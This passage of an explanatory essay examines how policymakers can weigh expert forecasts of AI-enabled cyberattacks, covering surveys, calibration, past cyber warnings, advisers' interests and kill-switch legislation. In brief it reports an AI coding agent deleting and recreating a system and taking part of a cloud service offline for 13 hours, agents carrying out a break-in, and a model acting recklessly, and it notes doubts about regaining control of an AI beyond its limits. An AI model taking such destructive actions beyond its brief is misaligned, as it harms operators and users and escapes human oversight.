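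The chapter's details are more useful. Respondents thought the main difficulties would be the speed of attacks and the lower skill required to carry them out, and 90 per cent rated AI-assisted discovery and weaponising of flaws a high or critical risk. But 81 per cent also expected AI to improve every kind of defence on the list. Nobody was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace, and nearly half said this would depend entirely on how the system was built. Several wrote that the real danger was ordinary neglect. One did not expect AI to "break security" but thought it would be very good at finding the gaps that most organisations already have.

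### How far to trust the figures

IST invited 350 people through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 to those who finished. People who worry about AI were probably more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the questions, which would raise the median. Inviting more people in the same way would make the results more precise but would not remove this kind of bias, although the foreword describes "a sample size designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased". IST acknowledges in the methods chapter that the sample may overrepresent people interested in AI risk, and that every respondent saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour those near the top.

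The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey and partnered with IST on it, also hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. IST says its authors are solely responsible for the analysis, and there is no sign that anyone altered the answers. But a funder with a cause can still influence the choice of questions.

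The other large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), had a different design. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used the Delphi method, as SaferAI had for its ransomware estimates, but in three online rounds.

| | National security survey | AI expert study |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 111 practitioners, all in the US | 272 experts in 37 countries |
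| When | April–July 2026 | September–November 2025 |
| Method | One questionnaire | Three rounds with feedback |
| Outside support | Future of Life Institute | Commonwealth Bank of Australia |
| Prominent figure | 33% (median) for AI operating outside human control within ten years | 21% (mean) for a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks within five years |

The two figures in the last row measure different things. The AI experts counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Their category also combined cyberattacks with biological, chemical and autonomous weapons, so 21 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of a cyber catastrophe alone. The estimate fell to 12 per cent when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, affordable precautions,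 but each expert may have imagined different precautions.

An extreme estimate also affects the mean more than the median. If nine experts say 2 per cent and a tenth says 60, the median is 2 per cent and the mean is 7.8.

The AI experts' numbers may be too high. They gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with precautions. If the risks were unrelated, there would be about a 71 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures in this way, because the risks are probably connected and nobody asked the experts about the total. But the result suggests that people filling in a form may be reluctant to write very small numbers. The paper also cites research in which specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good records did, and it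 describes its own figures as a summary of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

*Calibration* means that events a person calls 30 per cent likely happen about 30 per cent of the time. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Neither group has such a record for AI catastrophes, because none has happened. A single event could not show whether a forecast of 33 per cent was right.

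The surveys are better evidence of what specialists believe and where they differ. Both groups put deliberate misuse near the top of their concerns. In the IST survey, 72 per cent of respondents placed it among the three greatest threats to US security, and the AI experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks when naming their three main worries. This agreement can help a minister decide what to study first. However, the two studies are not fully independent, because Tkeshelashvili, who led the IST survey, is also listed as a contributor to the other.

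Agreement among security specialists can also hide doubts among experts in another field. About 70 per cent of the small group who answered the questions in IST's chapter on biological and chemical weapons thought AI already increased the risk of biological weapons or would do so within three years. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said at the launch event that this was more agreement than she usually finds among people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. The security specialists may know more about who wants such weapons, while the biologists know how hard it is to grow and spread a pathogen.

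### The record of security warnings

Advisers without a track record of predictions about AI may have one on older threats, and the record of cybersecurity warnings is mixed. In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau warned the US Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers might derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate water supplies and shut down power across large parts of the country. No attack on that scale has happened, and when hackers cut off power in Ukraine in 2015, engineers restored it within about six hours.

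Thomas Rid, then at King's College London, gave the best-known reply in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012). He argued that an act of war has to be potentially violent, intended to force an opponent to do something, and political in purpose, and that no known cyberattack met all three conditions. He classed the attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, which states have practised for centuries. His argument has held up fairly well, but it addresses whether cyberattacks are war, not how much damage they can do. The NotPetya worm of 2017 was sabotage in Rid's terms and still cost about $10 billion.

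Other critics examined how exaggerated warnings affect policy. Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, compared the debate over cyber threats with the run-up to the Iraq War and feared that an inflated view of the threat would lead to unnecessary regulation of the internet. They also described a growing "cyber-industrial complex" of companies that might create demand for security products as well as supply them. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* draws on the history of technology and research on disasters to argue that an infrastructure failure is unlikely to cause a whole society to collapse. It warns that constant talk of doom encourages centralised and military control, and recommends resilience and local self-organisation instead.

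Some warnings were right. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending harmful commands to its controls, which showed that a cyberattack could destroy machinery. Three years later, investigators discovered Stuxnet, a program that had been damaging centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. In March and April 2017, the British health service's IT body told hospitals to install a patch for a Windows flaw. The WannaCry worm used that flaw in May and disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health trusts, according to the National Audit Office's investigation that year.

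The accurate warnings named a weakness and, in the hospitals' case, a remedy, while Panetta's speech mostly described consequences. This comparison is a little unfair, because people remember the specific warnings that came true and forget the hundreds of urgent alerts that led to nothing. A warning can also look false afterwards because people acted on it. Programmers spent years repairing date-handling faults before 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether few systems failed that night because the repairs had worked or because many had been unnecessary.

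A warning can be worth acting on even if it will probably turn out to be wrong. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, which would otherwise happen with probability *p*. Acting pays, on average, when

*p* > *C* / *L*

If installing a security patch costs a hospital £20,000 in overtime and postponed appointments, and an attack would cost £2 million, the hospital should act on any warning with more than a 1 per cent chance of being right. Acting on every such warning would save money even if 98 in 100 were false. A warning used to justify a new surveillance law needs much stronger evidence, because the law is costly and hard to reverse.

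### The predictions of February 2026

On 26 February, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026) reported that former officials and leading experts agreed that a major AI-enabled cyberattack was coming. One of them was Panetta, who had given his Pearl Harbor speech more than 13 years earlier.

In Axios' summary, the prediction has no deadline and no definition of "major", so it is hard to score. The Binance theft in October was enormous, but most of its steps needed no AI. OpenAI's agents did nearly all the work in the Hugging Face break-in, but the damage was modest. A supporter could count either event as fulfilling the prediction, and a critic could reject both. The experts could have prevented this argument by predicting, for example, that by the end of 2027 an attack would cost more than $1 billion and investigators would conclude that it could not have been done without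 AI.

The experts disagreed more about what to do. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expects AI agents to attack and defend "with not a lot of humans in either loop". Chris Inglis, the former national cyber director, warned against removing people completely, because defenders need to know who made a decision and why. Axios supported Inglis's point with a *Financial Times* report that an AI coding agent had taken part of Amazon's cloud service offline for 13 hours after deciding to delete and recreate the system it was working on.

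### What advisers stand to gain

Mandia may well be right, and his experience investigating break-ins is a good reason to listen to him. But he was starting an AI security company when he made his forecast, and the company would benefit if customers believed him. General Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA who also spoke to Axios, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

An expert's interests can bias their advice in a direction that is not obvious. An AI developer may exaggerate a model's hacking ability to impress customers or play it down to avoid regulation. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the developers' industry body, says that today's cyber capabilities pose credible risks but follow a long trend and are not an unexpected jump. The speaker disclaimed lobbying for specific measures, but a steady trend sounds less like a reason for emergency rules. The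 claim can be checked, and the AI Security Institute's measurements are some evidence against it, because two models in spring 2026 did substantially better than even the institute's faster trend had predicted.

Government advisers have interests too. An intelligence agency that advises on who may use a flaw-finding model is also likely to use the flaws. The NSA exploits that leaked in 2017 show that this conflict of interest is real. *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, an essay on the reaction to Claude Mythos, points out that governments are the only legitimate organisations with a reason to find software flaws and keep them secret, because their spies can use them. The author accepts that governments need such abilities, but uses the point to warn against giving the state too much control in response to Mythos.

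Governments could rely less on advisers with a stake in the outcome if they had more expertise of their own. IST's respondents complained that officials lack the staff and tests to check what AI companies tell them. One feared that companies would use this gap to shape policy to favour profit. Britain's AI Security Institute is one attempt to close the gap, though it needs the companies' cooperation to test their unreleased models.

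### Who should decide

On 2 June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government's later actions, including the export-control order against Anthropic, amount to licensing in practice.

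The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* supports giving the executive branch this role, because somebody has to set priorities when every organisation needs to strengthen its defences within months.

At a discussion recorded in the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026), Elizabeth Chernow of the broadband company Comcast said that AI companies should not decide by themselves which defenders get early access to powerful models. She wanted a transparent process involving the operators of critical infrastructure. Comcast is such an operator and would probably benefit, but her argument is still reasonable because a private company has no public mandate to choose between a hospital and a bank.

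*A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026) compares who would hold power under several competing proposals in Congress. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt frontier models. A bill from Senator John Kennedy would leave an emergency switch in private hands. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors, on the argument that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

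The choice of department affects who gives advice. Homeland Security contains CISA, whose staff know how to coordinate a response to a break-in. Commerce contains NIST, whose testing centre evaluates models. But a civilian department can also act abruptly. In June, without an interagency review, Commerce ordered Anthropic to restrict its models.

Fidler and Kristoffersen welcome Congress's interest but warn that invoking "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. Fidler, a legal scholar, had already made the broader argument in an article that the Berkman Klein Center's *Cybersecurity Mission Creep* (2026) describes as forthcoming in the University of Illinois Law Review. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *Cybersecurity Mission Creep in the US* (2026), American policymakers have recast misinformation, children's use of social media and even antitrust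 as cybersecurity problems. Recasting an issue this way makes it seem urgent enough to override other concerns, and politicians defer to specialists. The public then finds it harder to see who made the real choice and why.

This could happen with a kill switch. Suppose that halting a model would cost its users $2 billion a day, and officials fear an attack that would cost $50 billion. By the formula above, a one-day halt that would prevent the attack is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above 4 per cent. Security specialists can help to estimate that chance, but they have no special authority to decide whether hospitals that use the model should bear part of the cost, or how many false alarms the public should tolerate. If the law simply allows the secretary to act "for cybersecurity", whoever decides those questions won't have to explain their answers.

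There is still a good case for giving security agencies a large role. They have intelligence about hostile states that no civilian regulator or company can match. They keep staff on duty at night, can usually handle details of unrepaired flaws without leaking them, and have practised responding to attacks within hours. IST's respondents named speed of response as a major gap in defending against AI threats more often than anything else. Fidler's criticism is also weaker for AI than for antitrust, because a model that breaks into other people's computers really is a cybersecurity problem.

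The case for letting security agencies make decisions about AI is strongest in an emergency. An agency could have the power to halt a model for three days, after which a civilian authority would have to publish reasons for extending the halt. Decisions that last for years, such as how much risk is acceptable and who gets access, are better left to legislators and regulators, who have to defend them in public. The agencies would still supply much of the evidence, and ministers would need to question it as they would a company's.

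### Questions to put to an adviser

Suppose an adviser tells a minister that AI agents will probably black out a large city within two years. The minister cannot test the claim but can find out what it is based on.

A good first question for an adviser is, "What have you done yourself that bears on this?" An adviser who has broken into power companies' office networks with permission can say how easily an agent might get in. An engineer who has run a substation is a better judge of whether an intruder could keep the power off for more than a few hours. If the adviser has done neither, the minister should ask whose judgement the adviser is repeating, because five advisers repeating the same report count as one source.

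The minister should then ask who pays the adviser, and what the adviser would gain or lose if the government followed the advice. Nearly everyone with useful knowledge has some interest in the outcome, so it would be foolish to exclude them all. Claims that go against an adviser's interest deserve extra weight. For example, Anthropic's admission that its model had behaved recklessly is more convincing than its praise for the model would be. It also helps to hear from two people with opposite interests and note which facts neither disputes.

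Striking numbers need particular care. At the June discussion, Ari Schwartz, who runs a coalition of cybersecurity companies, said that one company had faced 50 known exploits for its software two years earlier, while Mythos was now finding 40 a day, which he called a 300-fold change. But the first figure covers exploits that were already known, while the second covers flaws that a model found when somebody went looking. The company may have a serious problem, but the comparison doesn't show that attacks on it have risen 300-fold. The minister could ask what each number measures, who produced it, and whether anyone outside the company has seen the data.

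Finally, the adviser should say what would change their mind, and by when. An answer such as "I would be less worried if no agent had got from an office network to working grid controls in a realistic test by next December" is useful because it names a test and a date, unlike "You can never be too careful." Dario Amodei's disputed warning about a swarm of agents does well by this standard because people can check it after six to 12 months.

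The minister's office should write these answers down and later check them against what happened. If an adviser has given an 80 per cent chance to each of 20 events, about 16 of them should have happened. If only eight did, the minister has good reason to discount the adviser's next warning, even if the adviser is distinguished.
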